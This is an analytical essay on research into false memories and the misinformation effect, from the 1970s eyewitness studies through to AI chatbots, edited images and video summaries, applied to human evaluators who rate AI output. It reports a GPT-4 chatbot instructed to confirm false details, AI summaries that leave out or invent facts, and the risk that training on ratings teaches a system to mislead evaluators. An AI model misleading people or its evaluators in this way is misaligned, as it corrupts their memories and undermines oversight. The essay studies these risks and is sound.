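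Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 Americans and gave them two minutes to look through 24 images, including holiday snaps, news photographs and portraits. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and looked at a second set. One group of 50 saw the same images again. Another saw versions in which an AI tool had changed 12 of the 24, for example by removing a bride's smile or adding a military vehicle to a street. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, one group's made from the original images and the other's from the edited ones. Everyone then answered one question about each original image, such as whether the bride had been smiling, with "unsure" as an option. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives the results for the 12 images they chose to edit.

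| What participants saw after the originals | Wrong answers | Compared with control | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same images (control) | 19% | | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the originals | 24% | 1.25 times | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 31% | 1.67 times | 5.0 |
| Videos made from the edited images | 39% | 2.05 times | 5.4 |

Most of the increase in wrong answers came from the edits. Edited still images raised the share by 12 percentage points, and turning them into videos added another 7, though that further rise could be due to chance. Some evidence suggests that the videos misled people more than the still images did, because correct answers fell from 54% with edited images to 44% with videos of them, a statistically reliable drop. Only people who saw videos of edited images were reliably more confident in their wrong answers than the control group.

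The four groups did equally well on the 12 unedited images, so the edits themselves must have caused the extra errors. But counting every wrong answer as a false memory overstates the effect. The control group got 19% wrong without seeing any altered image, so the alterations changed closer to 12% to 20% of answers than the 31% to 39% in the table. The count also includes anyone who remembered both versions of the bride but mixed up which came first. That is an ordinary source monitoring error, and much less serious than remembering a childhood event that never took place.

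People made the errors even though the second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image" and the instructions had described it as a filtered version of the first. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such labels may not be enough protection, but they had no group without labels and so couldn't measure whether the label helped. People who were more sceptical of the media, or more familiar with AI filters, did not make reliably fewer errors.

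Nobody in this experiment read a written description of the edits, so we don't know whether a sentence mentioning a military vehicle would have worked as well as a picture of one. Gillian Murphy, who led the Irish mall replication, and three co-authors compared text with video in another 2023 study. They told 436 people about remakes of well-known films, some of them invented, such as a version of The Matrix starring Will Smith. Some participants read short descriptions of the invented remakes, and others watched deepfake clips, in which software had put a new actor's face into the original film. On average, 49% came to remember a remake that did not exist, and the clips were no more effective than the text.

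This high rate probably owes a lot to how plausible the films were, because people can easily believe they once heard about a remake that was never made. The comparison between clips and text doesn't depend on that plausibility, and it suggests that an AI system that can only write may mislead people about such things nearly as well as one that can generate video. The comparison may not hold for video made to be as persuasive as possible, because neither team chose its clips for their effect on memory. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mostly ran the video tool on its automatic settings and added instructions only when it handled an image poorly.

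## Changing what people remember of something they have just seen

The people who saw the edited wedding picture had looked at the original only minutes earlier. Psychologists were running misinformation experiments of this kind, mostly with a few misleading words instead of a picture, before they began studying invented childhood events. These experiments are also closer to the work of an evaluator who sat through a meeting and approves an AI system's summary of it from memory.

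### A verb and a road sign

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other guessed about 41 miles per hour on average, while those who read "contacted" guessed about 32. The averages for "collided", "bumped" and "hit" fell in between.

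Speed is hard to judge, so the verb may only have swayed people who were hesitating between two numbers. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, with 150 students, in which they also asked about something concrete. They asked 50 students about the cars' speed using "smashed into", asked 50 using "hit", and asked the other 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether there had been any broken glass in the film, which contained none. In the "smashed" group 32% said they had seen some, against 14% in the "hit" group and 12% of the students with no question about speed. About two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly, and the difference between the two verbs is nine people.

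Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested memory for a detail that is easier to get right. They showed 195 students 30 slides, for about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun drove up to a junction, turned right and knocked down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield (give-way) sign. The students then answered 20 questions. Question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. About half of the students got the version that named the sign they had not seen. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students picked the slide they had seen from each pair they were shown.

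Seventy-five percent of the students whose question had named the right sign picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, worse than they would have done by guessing. The question mentioned the sign only in passing, while asking about another car.

In another of their experiments, 80 students saw a different accident and then read a description of it, supposedly by someone who had looked at the slides for much longer. The description got some details wrong, such as mentioning a shovel leaning against a tree where the slide had shown skis. Students picked the right slide 55% of the time for details that the description got wrong and 71% for details that it left alone. Loftus and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because the shovel a reader imagines may not look like the shovel in the test, whereas one stop sign looks much like another.

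Loftus and colleagues also varied the timing, with 648 students and delays of up to a week before the test. When the misleading question came straight after the slides, 46% of the students later picked the right slide. When it came just before the test, only 31.5% did. Students whose questionnaire mentioned no sign did well at first, with up to 87% correct, but were only guessing after two days. Loftus and colleagues think that a faded memory is easier to alter. Later researchers made a similar point with discrepancy detection, the principle that a person's recollection is more likely to change if they don't immediately notice that new information conflicts with it.

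In most conditions the students were more confident when they were right, but those who encountered the wrong sign just before the test were more confident when they were wrong. So an evaluator who reads a document on Monday and an AI system's summary of it on Wednesday is badly placed to spot an error, and may not feel unsure.

The basic result held up in a 2025 experiment by Wiechert and colleagues, in which misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. FORRT, an open-science group, lists the experiment in its replication record for the 1978 paper.

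### Whether the original memory is gone

Loftus and colleagues thought that the students had merged the question with what they had seen, so that the original sign either changed in their memory or became too weak to retrieve. This was a bold claim at a time when many people believed that memories are permanent. Part of the support for this belief came from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who reported that stimulating patients' brains during operations revived scenes from their past. But only 40 of his 1,100 patients described anything like a memory, and only five described a complete episode.

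There are two less dramatic explanations of the wrong answers, and Loftus and colleagues tested both in the 1978 paper. The first is that students remembered the sign they had seen but chose the other one to please the experimenter, or because they assumed the questionnaire was right. To test this, the researchers gave 90 students the test and then told them the questionnaire might have mentioned a sign they had not seen. They asked the students which sign they thought they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Seventeen of the 30 misled students had picked the wrong slide, and only two of these 17 now said they had seen one sign and read about the other. Conscious compliance therefore seems to explain few of the errors, although students who had committed to an answer minutes earlier may have been reluctant to change it.

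The other explanation is that many students never took in the sign. Loftus and colleagues asked another 90 students to fill in a diagram of the junction directly after the slides, and 45% drew or named the right sign. Among the students whose diagram included a sketch of the car, which drew their attention to the junction, a little over half did. Loftus and colleagues concluded that at least half of the students had stored the sign, but a large minority may not have.

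In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that this minority could produce the whole effect. Their experiments used slides of a theft in which, for example, a hammer appeared and a text later mentioned a screwdriver. Suppose two groups of 100 people see the hammer, and only the second group then reads about a screwdriver. In each group, 40 people remember the hammer and 60 never noticed which tool it was. When the test offers a hammer and a screwdriver, the 60 in the first group guess, and half of them are right. In the second group, 40 of the 60 choose the screwdriver because they remember it from the text and have no memory of the hammer, and the other 20 guess.

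| | Not misled | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the hammer | 40 | 40 |
| Never noticed it, and choose the screwdriver from the text | 0 | 40 |
| Never noticed it, and guess | 60 | 20 |
| Correct when the choice is hammer or screwdriver | 70 | 50 |
| Correct when the choice is hammer or wrench | 70 | 70 |

The misled group does 20 points worse even though nobody in it has lost a memory. If 10 of the 40 people who remember the hammer also remember the text and decide the text must be right, the misled group drops to 40%, which is worse than guessing, much like the students in 1978.

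The last row is the test that McCloskey and Zaragoza devised. They offered the hammer and a new tool, such as a wrench, and left out the screwdriver. People who never noticed the tool can't use the text to choose between a hammer and a wrench, so they guess, as do controls who never noticed it. If the text had damaged people's memory of the hammer, the misled group would still do worse. In six experiments, the misled group got about 72% right, against 75% for the controls. On the usual test with the screwdriver, the misled group did far worse than the controls. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information doesn't impair memory of the original event.

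Loftus and Schooler (1985) conceded that choosing the suggested item on the old test is hard to interpret as evidence of impaired memory, because it could come from compliance, from never having stored the original, or from an altered memory. But the new test may be too easy, since a person whose memory of the hammer has weakened could still find it more familiar than a wrench. Later researchers found that misled people took longer to answer on the new test, even when they were right, which suggests some interference. In a pooled analysis of dozens of experiments using the new test, misled participants did worse than controls by a few percentage points. The loss of the original memory is probably real, but it explains only a small part of the gap on the old test.

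Most of the rest seems to come from people who remember the suggestion but are wrong about where they got it, or don't consider the question. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed people a picture and then a text that mentioned things the picture didn't contain. When asked only whether they recognized each thing, many people said yes to the suggested ones. When asked whether each thing had been in the picture, the text, both or neither, people mostly traced the suggested ones to the text, and the effect disappeared.

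Lindsay then ran a stricter test. Before it began, he truthfully told participants that none of the answers in the text were correct, so anyone who knew an answer came from the text had reason to leave it out. People who had read the text just before the test, two days after the slides, were able to do this. People who had read it right after the slides, in similar circumstances, still reported some of the suggested details as things they had seen. They can't have been deferring to the text, because they knew its answers were wrong. This is the best evidence that suggestion can cause real memory errors and not only change what people are willing to say. Both groups were also worse at recalling the original details, which again suggests some memory impairment.

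In the 1978 study, misleading information did the most damage when it came just before the test, but in Lindsay's experiment that timing did the least. The 1978 students had no reason to ask themselves where their idea of the sign came from, while Lindsay's participants did. Recent misinformation is vivid, so it influences people who don't think about its source, but people who do can easily identify it.

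An evaluator who approves a wrong summary has made the same mistake whether they misremember the meeting, never noticed the point, or assume the software was paying closer attention. But the cause affects what would have prevented the mistake. Asking evaluators where they got the idea could help those who remember both versions, but not those who never noticed the detail. They have to look at the original again.

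### A chatbot that asks leading questions

An AI system can put the false detail into a question, as Loftus did, and then respond to the answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues tested whether responding makes the suggestion stronger. Their result is early and comes from a chatbot built on GPT-4, but many later writers start from it.

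In one experiment, 200 people watched a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery in a shop. They couldn't pause it, and they answered all later questions from memory. After they played Pac-Man, one group of 50 was asked no questions at this stage. Another 50 filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question asked about a security camera near where the robbers "dropped off the car", but the robbers had come on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and a fourth answered them from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers.

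Chan and colleagues told this last chatbot to confirm any answer that fitted the false detail and to add details about it. When a participant agreed that there was a camera where the car stopped, the chatbot called the answer correct, added that the footage might show the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention. They also instructed it to tell people who rejected a false detail that their answer didn't match the evidence.

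Everyone then rated 25 statements about the video from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted any rating above 4 on the five critical questions as a false memory. The table gives the share of those questions on which people had a false memory.

| What participants did after the video | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
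| Form with leading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot with the same questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with the same questions and feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language model's feedback raised the false-memory rate by about 10 percentage points over the scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions. The scripted chatbot did not reliably produce more false memories than the paper-style form. Much of the effect is therefore the ordinary misinformation effect. The language model did add to it, but by less than a reader would infer from the comparison Chan and colleagues put first, in which participants formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group.

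Chan and colleagues point out that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot persisted after a week. Their rate was almost exactly the same as before, but the control group's rate nearly doubled, so the ratio between the two fell from more than three to less than two. The first questionnaire may have planted some of the control group's false memories, because it included questions about the false details, such as whether participants had seen a tattoo on one of the robbers.

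They also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 chatbot as in the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.475. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1 on their confidence scale, so averages this low must include people who had no false memories and scored zero. Part of the doubling therefore only repeats the finding that more people in the chatbot group had false memories.

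It is also unclear how many of these answers were memories. One participant told the chatbot that they weren't sure there had been a robber with a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. The participant later answered yes to the question about the tattoo. A sensible witness might well do the same after seeing the robbery only once and being told, by what they understood to be a police system, that their account didn't match the records. The question asked what they had seen, but someone who only inferred that there must have been a tattoo may also answer yes, and Chan and colleagues did not ask where each detail had come from.

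Chan and colleagues compare the chatbot's behavior to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already think. The comparison fits only the half of the procedure in which the chatbot praised people for a wrong answer. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo, but the one in the experiment defended a set of false claims, using praise or contradiction as needed. It is therefore a better model of a system that promotes a particular falsehood than of one that tells users what they already think.

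They also found that people who knew more about AI in general formed more false memories, while people who were more used to chatbots formed fewer. These two kinds of experience probably overlap a good deal, so the opposite results are hard to interpret and a poor guide to which evaluators would be more resistant.

### Reading a summary, chatting, and writing with an assistant

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a second experiment by the group that ran the robbery study, had people read articles instead of watching something, and compared discussing an article with a chatbot to reading a summary of it. The 180 participants were assigned to five conditions. After reading, they did nothing further, read an honest summary, read a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false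 information.

The misleading summary led to more false memories, and the misleading chatbot led to significantly more than the summary did. According to an online summary of *Slip Through the Chat*, the articles were about a shoplifting case in Britain, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election, and people who talked to the misleading chatbot were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as people who only read the articles. The ratio is similar to the one from the robbery study, but the two are not independent estimates of the same thing, since the materials and comparisons differ, and each of the five conditions had only about 36 people.

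A conversation may have more effect than a summary because people pay closer attention to it. It may also have more effect because it takes longer and repeats the same false claim several times, and then a long enough summary could work as well. The comparison can't show which explanation is right. It also varied only what people were told, so it doesn't separate people who came to remember a false detail from people who thought the chatbot had read the article more carefully than they had. It measured what people remembered, which gives little idea of how they would have answered with the article open.

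Pataranutaporn says in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that people who got the misleading summaries or conversations also retained less of the true information in the articles, and were less confident about the true things they did recall. For an evaluator, this could be worse than remembering a false detail, because someone who has lost confidence in what they correctly remember is less likely to object to the next error.

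In both experiments, researchers had written the false claims in advance. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, looked at what happens when nobody is trying to mislead. They showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an indoor robbery, waited 15 minutes, and asked them to write a witness statement with the help of GPT. Half used the ordinary assistant, and half used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, they answered questions about the facts, their impressions of the people in the video, and the assistant.

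People who used the ordinary assistant developed their own ways of working with it. Some had it build on what they already recalled, some treated it as a coach, and some asked it for details they might have missed. Asking for missed details is risky because an assistant that has only what the witness typed can only guess at them from what robberies are usually like, which also makes the guesses sound plausible. Among these users, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what the assistant wrote. With the protocol, how clearly people felt they remembered was a better match for how well they actually did. Users of the ordinary assistant also judged the intruder more harshly.

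This is weak evidence about the size of any memory effect. Everyone used an AI assistant, so we can't say whether people would have remembered more or less without one. The researchers recruited a small group through their own social network, and half of the participants used GPT every day. Participants relied on memory for the video, and the factual questions didn't distinguish what they remembered seeing from what they had decided while writing the statement. The study is more useful as a description of how a false detail could get into a statement without anyone intending it, since the witness requests the detail, reads it in fluent prose, and signs the prose as their own.

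### AI summaries of a video

In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington revisited the stop sign experiment. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) first measured how often AI summaries of a video contain mistakes, then tested how a mistake affects people who have watched the same video.

In the first part of the study, the researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. One clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, to describe each clip factually and neutrally five times, which produced 20 summaries. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that each summary contained seven to 21 errors. On average, they left out about half of the central details, and 19 of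 the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Sixty per cent included something that was not in the video, such as extra pedestrians. Two clips and one prompt are too few to estimate how often AI systems make such mistakes in general.

In the second part, 328 American adults watched one of the clips. A day or two later, they read a summary of it and took a 12-question test, and they could not rewatch the clip. One question asked whether it had shown a stop sign or a yield sign. ChatGPT wrote the summaries, and the researchers edited them so that some named the right sign and others the wrong one. Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

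These two percentages are close to the 75% and 41% from 1978, and McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection also applies to them. Suppose that of every 100 participants, 28 remembered the sign and stuck to it, 39 didn't remember it and chose the one in the summary, and 33 didn't remember it and guessed. After an accurate summary, the 28, the 39 and half of the 33 would be right, or about 84%. After a misleading one, the 39 would be wrong, leaving about 45%. These are almost exactly the observed rates, and again the summary hasn't erased anyone's memory. You can always find three such numbers for two percentages, so they aren't evidence that this is what happened. But the result doesn't rule it out, and the 1978 students who read nothing about the sign were already guessing after two days.

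The 39-point gap also combines the errors that misleading summaries caused with the help that accurate ones probably gave, since every summary described the sign, correctly or incorrectly. A group whose summary left out the sign would have shown the size of each effect.

SmarterArticles cites the answers to the other questions as evidence that people had kept the rest of the video and replaced one piece of it. For example, 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or by night. But daylight is easy to notice, and a person watching a car hit a pedestrian may well ignore the sign. Remembering the light is therefore weak evidence that people ever had a memory of the sign to replace.

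Sim, Eiger and Kohno also told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Khusainov (2026), who covered the study for the Russian site Medical Insider, reports that among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those who thought an AI system had written it got the sign right, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. If people were deferring to the summary, they deferred to both kinds of author about equally. Each group probably had only about 80 people, though, so the study could have missed a difference of 10 points. The test asked about the original video, which should have discouraged people from repeating the summary, but it did not ask where they had got the sign from. The result therefore separates memory from deference no better than the first experiment of 1978 did.

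Sim, Eiger and Kohno's most important conclusion for evaluators is that an AI system's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct them. The experiment supports this well enough for someone who judges the summary from memory, because that person will approve the wrong sign whichever explanation is right. It does not cover someone who can replay the video, though replay isn't complete protection. Møller and Pierri (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, found that a deceptive assistant lowered accuracy even when people had the video available. The problem is particularly relevant to police forces, because some now use software to draft reports from body-camera recordings. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards for such reports in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*.

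The planted error also differed from the most common error in the first part of the study. The researchers planted a wrong sign, a small substitution that a viewer may have no way of noticing. The most common error was leaving out the collision. Most people who watched the clip would presumably notice that, because the collision is the one thing they are sure to remember, but the experiment didn't test omissions. An evaluator who hadn't watched the clip could read 19 of those 20 summaries without learning that there had been an accident.

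## Whether warnings, training and corrections work

Developers could try to protect evaluators by warning them before they read an AI system's output, prompting them to reconsider before they give a verdict, or telling them afterwards which statements were false. Psychologists have tested all three on people whose memories they had tried to distort. The largest improvements came when someone who knew the truth told people which item was suspect or false, and evaluators usually have nobody to do that.

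### Warning people in advance

People resist misinformation fairly well if they distrust its source from the start. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, describe a 1980 experiment in which the misleading account of a car accident came from the driver's lawyer, and the misinformation effect practically disappeared. In another, from 1982, telling participants that an inexperienced police cadet had written the report reduced the effect if they were told before reading it, but not if they were told afterwards. Timing may matter less than this result suggests, because in a later experiment, covered in Neuroscience News' *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy*, a warning helped about equally whether it came before or after a misleading account of a crime.

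*Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (Higham, Blank and Luna, 2017) suggests that advance warnings work because people can pick out the false details as they read them. To do this, readers must have seen the original event and been warned about the text they are reading.

Teaching people to distrust AI in general did much less. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 people to test the influence of a misleading article written by an AI system. The article swayed people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human. Material designed to lower trust in AI-generated information did so, but did not reliably reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's content after people had read it did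 reduce its influence. Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* adds that a simple disclaimer, similar to those on real AI platforms, had no effect.

### Training people to trace their memories

Training could do more than a notice because it gives people a method. Bücken and colleagues tested a training with the blind implantation method, in which participants receive a false record of their own earlier answers. Participants received the training one day after they first saw the false record and just before they saw it again. The study therefore tested whether people could overcome a suggestion they had already received, and it can't show whether training beforehand would have protected them.

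The 137 people in the training group learned that memories have different sources and that false memories exist. They then did three exercises and received feedback on their mistakes. In the first, they watched someone clean out a coffee machine while talking about other chores, then said which actions they had seen and which they had only heard about. In the second, they separated what a video of a theft had shown from what an eyewitness had reported. In the third, they watched a video of a family walking in the countryside, imagined a dog with them, and later said whether the dog had been in the video. The 139 people in the comparison group learned how playing an instrument affects the brain and played Tetris for five minutes.

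Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the comparison group believed or remembered the false event. Both rates were higher than the previous day's 18%, so seeing the false record a second time had strengthened the suggestion. Bücken and colleagues had hoped the training would halve the share of people who reported the event and added their own details. That share was 13.1% with training and 11.5% without, which rules out a halving but not a small benefit.

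Similar lessons had produced modest gains before. Bücken and colleagues cite two experiments in which an educational video about memory raised the share of correct answers about misled details from 59% to 64% and from 56% to 62%. They suggest that their own training may have been too easy for adults or had too many steps to apply at once. The false record may also have made the lesson ineffective, because someone who has just learned to ask where an idea came from will look for another person who might have planted it, and here there seemed to be none.

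At the end, the researchers told everyone that one of the five events was false and asked which. The trained group did slightly better, with 69% right against 62%, but the difference could be due to chance. About a third of all participants picked an event they had originally reported as real, and they were nearly as confident as those who were right. An evaluator who learns only that a report contains one error may well reject a true statement and keep the false one.

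### Warning people just before the test

Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers in which the warning came after the misinformation and immediately before the memory test. The table shows how often people correctly remembered the original details, averaged over the experiments that compared warned and unwarned groups directly.

| | No misleading information about the detail | Misleading information about the detail | Gap |
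|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 74.7% | 51.5% | 23.2 points |
| Warning before the test | 71.4% | 63.3% | 8.1 points |

The warnings removed about two thirds of the effect. Blank and Launay also report that 43% of the original effect remained, but they calculated this by dividing one odds ratio by another. Because an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, this method would give a figure of 29% even if a warning worked perfectly, so the gap in percentage points is a better measure.

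A warning can also make people doubt things they remember correctly. Here that effect was about three points and could be due to chance, while answers about details people had been misled about improved by almost 12 points. A newer review, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, also finds that warnings given after the misinformation reduce its effect.

Blank and Launay found no reliable difference in how well different kinds of warning worked. Some of the warnings mentioned only that the account might contain errors, and others stated that it did. A few told people that nothing in the account was a correct answer, as Lindsay did in the experiment described earlier, and two papers used warnings that named the false detail. The result is encouraging because in ordinary life people can warn only that errors are possible. But some of the groups were very small,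 and Blank and Launay think a larger set of studies might show a difference.

In three studies the researchers also explained why they had planted the false details, and no reliable misinformation effect remained. Blank was an author on two of these studies. The advantage of these warnings over others was no longer statistically significant in a more cautious analysis.

Higham and colleagues compared a general warning with a specific one. They showed 48 students 15 slides of a staged murder scene, each followed by a short text with one error, such as a bungalow where the slide had shown a two-storey house. All the students then read that the texts had contained some inaccurate details. For half of them, the test also marked questions in red if the text had given false information on that point and in green if it had not.

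With only the general warning, students did worse on the questions about misled details than on the others. With the colours, they did about equally well on both. The experiment had no group without a warning, so the general warning may have helped somewhat. On the red questions, a student who remembered only the bungalow, and remembered that it came from the text, could also choose the other answer by elimination. Higham and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which participants had to recall the detail themselves, and again the specific warning worked better.

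Their results suggest why a general warning isn't enough. Students noticed only 38% of the conflicts between slides and texts. They were nearly always right when they had noticed a conflict, though the ones they noticed may have involved details they remembered well anyway. When they had missed a conflict and had only the general warning, they did worse than chance, because they knew some of the texts were wrong but had no reason to suspect that one.

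### Errors in AI-written police reports

In a 2026 study of police reports, Spearing and colleagues tested safeguards that don't require anyone to know where the errors are. A day after reading an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, 432 people read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and gave their impressions of the incident. The errors impaired people's memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

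The two safeguards were actively reviewing the report for errors and watching footage from the officer's body camera. The journal article describes them as "largely effective". The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes "partial protection", so the safeguards evidently did not remove the whole effect.

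Both safeguards gave people something to compare the report with, either their memory of the accurate summary or the footage. An officer who was at the scene would have both the footage and a memory of the incident. A prosecutor who reads the report months later has no such memory, so looking for errors would mainly catch those that contradict something else in the file. Only the footage could expose the rest.

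### Reversing an implanted memory without naming it

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, planted false memories and then tried to undo them without telling anyone what was false. According to the University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers works, 52 people took part. With help from the participants' parents, the researchers suggested two invented events to each person, such as running away or being in a car accident, alongside two real ones. Everyone had three interviews. For some participants, the interviewer applied little pressure, was friendly and said that the parents had supplied the stories. For the others, the interviewer used guided imagery, praised any details they offered and encouraged them to try harder.

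Two more interviews followed. In the first, the interviewer reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and asked where their memories of each of the four events came from. In the second, a new interviewer explained that repeated requests to recall something can create false memories, and asked participants to think about the events again with this in mind.

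| Stage | False memories with little pressure | False memories with strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After the first interview | about 15% | about 25% |
| After the third interview | 27% | 56% |
| After both attempts at reversal | about 15% | about 25% |

The attempts returned the rates to their level after the first interview and did much less damage to people's memories of the real events. A year later the false memory rate was 5%, but by then the researchers had told participants the truth. *Can Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Be Reversed Again?* (Wachendörfer, Heinz and Oeberst, 2025) repeated the experiment by Oeberst and colleagues, and both techniques again reduced false memories without affecting the quality of true ones.

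This apparent exception to the rule that people need to know which item is suspect may not be a real one, because the participants may have guessed that something was wrong. A new interviewer raised the subject of false memories in a study of childhood memories, which is a fairly strong hint, and with only four events the doubtful ones were easy to find. The reversal also worked better on memory than on belief. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unringing the bell* that about 60% of the people who had been under strong pressure still accepted the false event after both reversal attempts.

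Hartmut Blank, one of the researchers on the reversal study, thinks it helped that the reminders about sources strengthened people's trust in their own perspective. In an interview about a parent's story, that means trusting one's own lack of memory over what the parent said. In the blind method, the false record is supposedly the participant's own answer, so trusting oneself favours the false event. This may be why such reminders did not work in the training experiment by Bücken and colleagues, though the studies also differed in many other ways, including personal interviews instead of online questionnaires.

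### Telling people the truth

Greene and colleagues, the Irish researchers who repeated the mall study, also measured how well their debriefing worked. The interviewer told participants that the research team, not their relative, had made up the story about getting lost, and explained the reason for the deception and how memory can go wrong. Three days later, a senior researcher sent participants a survey. Because this researcher had not interviewed them, it was easier for them to answer frankly.

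| When the researchers asked | People who answered | Remembered getting lost | Believed it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debriefing | 123 | 13.8% | 52%, not counting those who remembered it |
| Right after the debriefing | 118 | 11% | 6.8% |
| Three days later | 101 | 6% | 8% |

Belief fell sharply within minutes, while memory faded more slowly. The share of people who believed in the event, including those who also remembered it, probably fell from about two thirds to 7%. Nine of the 13 people who still remembered the event right after the debriefing no longer believed in it. By the time of the survey, only two people both remembered and believed in it, and both seemed to be thinking of another occasion when they got lost, which may have been real.

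Memories that participants rated as clearer and easier to access were more likely to persist after the debriefing. Of the eight people who still believed in the event afterwards, four thought their relative must have been mistaken. Another said that after talking about the memory for so long, "you kind of feel like it is... like it is real".

The survey also asked whether participants had exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. 17% said they definitely or probably had, and 76% said they definitely or probably had not. If people's own accounts are reliable, compliance probably explains some of the reports in the Irish study but not most of them.

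Corrections don't always work this well. People who read that arson caused a fire may still believe it after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Blank and Launay cite evidence that the effect can disappear if the correction also explains why the original information was wrong. The Irish debriefing did this. The people who had invented the false event identified it and explained why they had made it up.

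### When nobody knows which statement is false

Outside the laboratory, the people giving the warning rarely know what is false. Bücken and colleagues point out that a police officer usually can't tell which parts of a witness's account came from a leading question or a conversation with a neighbour. Blank and Launay add that if someone did know, the warning would hardly be necessary, because they would recognize the error when the witness repeated it. Similarly, a developer who knows that a particular sentence in an AI system's answer is wrong has no need to ask an evaluator about it, except as a test.

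An evaluator can therefore expect a general warning at most. The experiments suggest that such a warning helps people who witnessed the original event, because they can check their memory of it. An evaluator who reads a report on code they have never seen has no such memory, so a warning that the report may contain errors gives them no way to find them. They might rate everything lower, including the true statements.

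A colleague or a second AI system could mark sentences that look doubtful, much as Higham and colleagues marked the questions. Their colours were always right, but a real checker would miss some errors. When students got a green question wrong, their average confidence in the answer was 68%, against 54% for students without colours who got such a question wrong. Higham and colleagues caution that the colours may only have made students more generous with their confidence ratings. But if green also made them less careful, an unreliable checker could make evaluators more confident in the errors it missed.

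Access to the original record is the most promising of these safeguards for an evaluator because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing where the error is. It takes time, since the evaluator has to look up every point that matters, including those that seem fine.

A later correction can change what the evaluator believes, but it doesn't change a rating they have already given. If developers have trained a system on that rating, they would have to remove the rating and repeat part of the training.

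## Two readings of the rates for an optimizer that addresses a human evaluator

A later correction can't take back a rating, so developers need to know how often evaluators initially accept a false statement. The memory experiments don't measure this rate. None of the implantation studies tested people judging an AI system's answer, and the researchers chose a story in advance instead of trying many and keeping the most effective one. Nash and colleagues were comparing the laboratory with therapy when they denied that laboratory rates are a maximum. Any conclusion about evaluators drawn from these rates is therefore an inference, not a finding of memory research.

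We can read the rates in two ways. On the floor reading, an optimizer would mislead evaluators at least as often as psychologists implant memories. On the poor-guide reading, the experiments differ so much from an optimizer addressing an evaluator that we can learn little about evaluators from the rates.

### The rates as a floor

The floor reading treats the rates as a minimum because the researchers did so little. The Irish researchers used one paragraph about a harmless event and two short interviews, and they told everyone the truth at the end. Coders still judged that about a third of participants had a false memory, and two thirds of participants said they either remembered the event or believed it had happened. The two thirds may be the more relevant figure for an evaluator, because a false belief is enough to make someone approve a false answer.

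An optimizer gets far more attempts, because developers collect ratings on large numbers of answers. If some way of describing results gets more approval than the results deserve, training will make the system use it more often, even though nobody asked for it. This can happen without the system representing the evaluator as someone to fool.

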